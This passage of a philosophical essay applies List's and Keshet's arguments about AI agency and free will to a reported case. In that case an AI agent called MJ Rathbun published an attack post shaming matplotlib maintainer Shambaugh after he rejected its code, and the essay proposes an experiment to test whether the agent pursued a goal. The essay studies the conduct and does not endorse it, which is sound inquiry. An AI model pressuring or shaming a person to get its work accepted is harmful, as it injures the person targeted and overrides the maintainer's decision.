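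List can agree, since he doesn't require a free agent to be unpredictable or its algorithm to be random. If the angry reply was a choice, he would look for that choice in whatever made the reply 30% likely rather than in the random draw. An engineer can also turn the randomness off, so that the model always takes the most probable token, and the question of whether the model chose anything would remain.

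Keshet's stronger objection is that a calculation of probabilities fully describes what the model does, so reasons and commitments have no further role. List's reply to this kind of argument is that a correct low-level description doesn't make a description in terms of goals wrong, whether of a person or a machine. Keshet allows that meaningful states might be physical, so he needs to explain why a brain can have them and a language model can't.

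Keshet argues that models learn only how words relate to other words and never connect them with the world. He extends this to models that also process images or sound, because they often rely too heavily on text. The argument is a problem for claims that a model understands what rain feels like. It is less clear whether the argument applies to an agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Keshet also says that models don't sample their own output during training. That is true when they learn to predict text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning on answers the model has generated. He could reply that a reward from outside still doesn't make anything matter to the model.

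On List's account, it also matters which system we are judging. He ascribes free will to the AI system as a whole, not to the computer it runs on. For MJ Rathbun, the whole presumably includes the persona file, the stored notes and the scheduler. The operator kept replacing the model, so these other parts may have given the agent most of its continuity. The persona would then be part of the agent. If we judge the model alone, the persona file is an outside influence, like a script given to an actor.

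List's conditions also suggest testing two explanations of the attack against each other. One is that the agent wanted matplotlib to accept its code, believed that Shambaugh was blocking it, and tried to shame him into giving in. The other comes from a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, who saw only a generic "callout" post adapted to the situation. On that explanation, the model continued an online quarrel in the usual way, with no further aim.

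Researchers could test the two explanations by telling copies of the agent that the project had already accepted the same change from someone else, so that an attack could no longer help. Attacks should then become rarer if the agent's goal made the difference, but stay about as common if it was only continuing a familiar kind of text. To meet List's third condition, the agent would also have to respond the same way in other, similar disputes, and one attack in February can't establish that, however purposeful it looked.

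Even if the agent passed this test, Keshet would say that it only behaved as if it had a goal, as Searle says of the thirsty lawn. He has a fair point about responsibility, because we expect responsible people not only to pursue goals but also to stand by what they said or take it back, and to act differently afterwards. Keshet notes that a model can argue for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in the next without ever having to reconcile the two. According to its persona file, MJ Rathbun would start each session afresh, with only its files as memory.

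A commitment could survive in such files, much as a forgetful person can keep promises by writing them in a diary. The agent apologised but left the attack online. It attacked nobody else, according to Shambaugh. But the operator had also told it to act more professionally, so we can't tell whether the apology affected what it did next.
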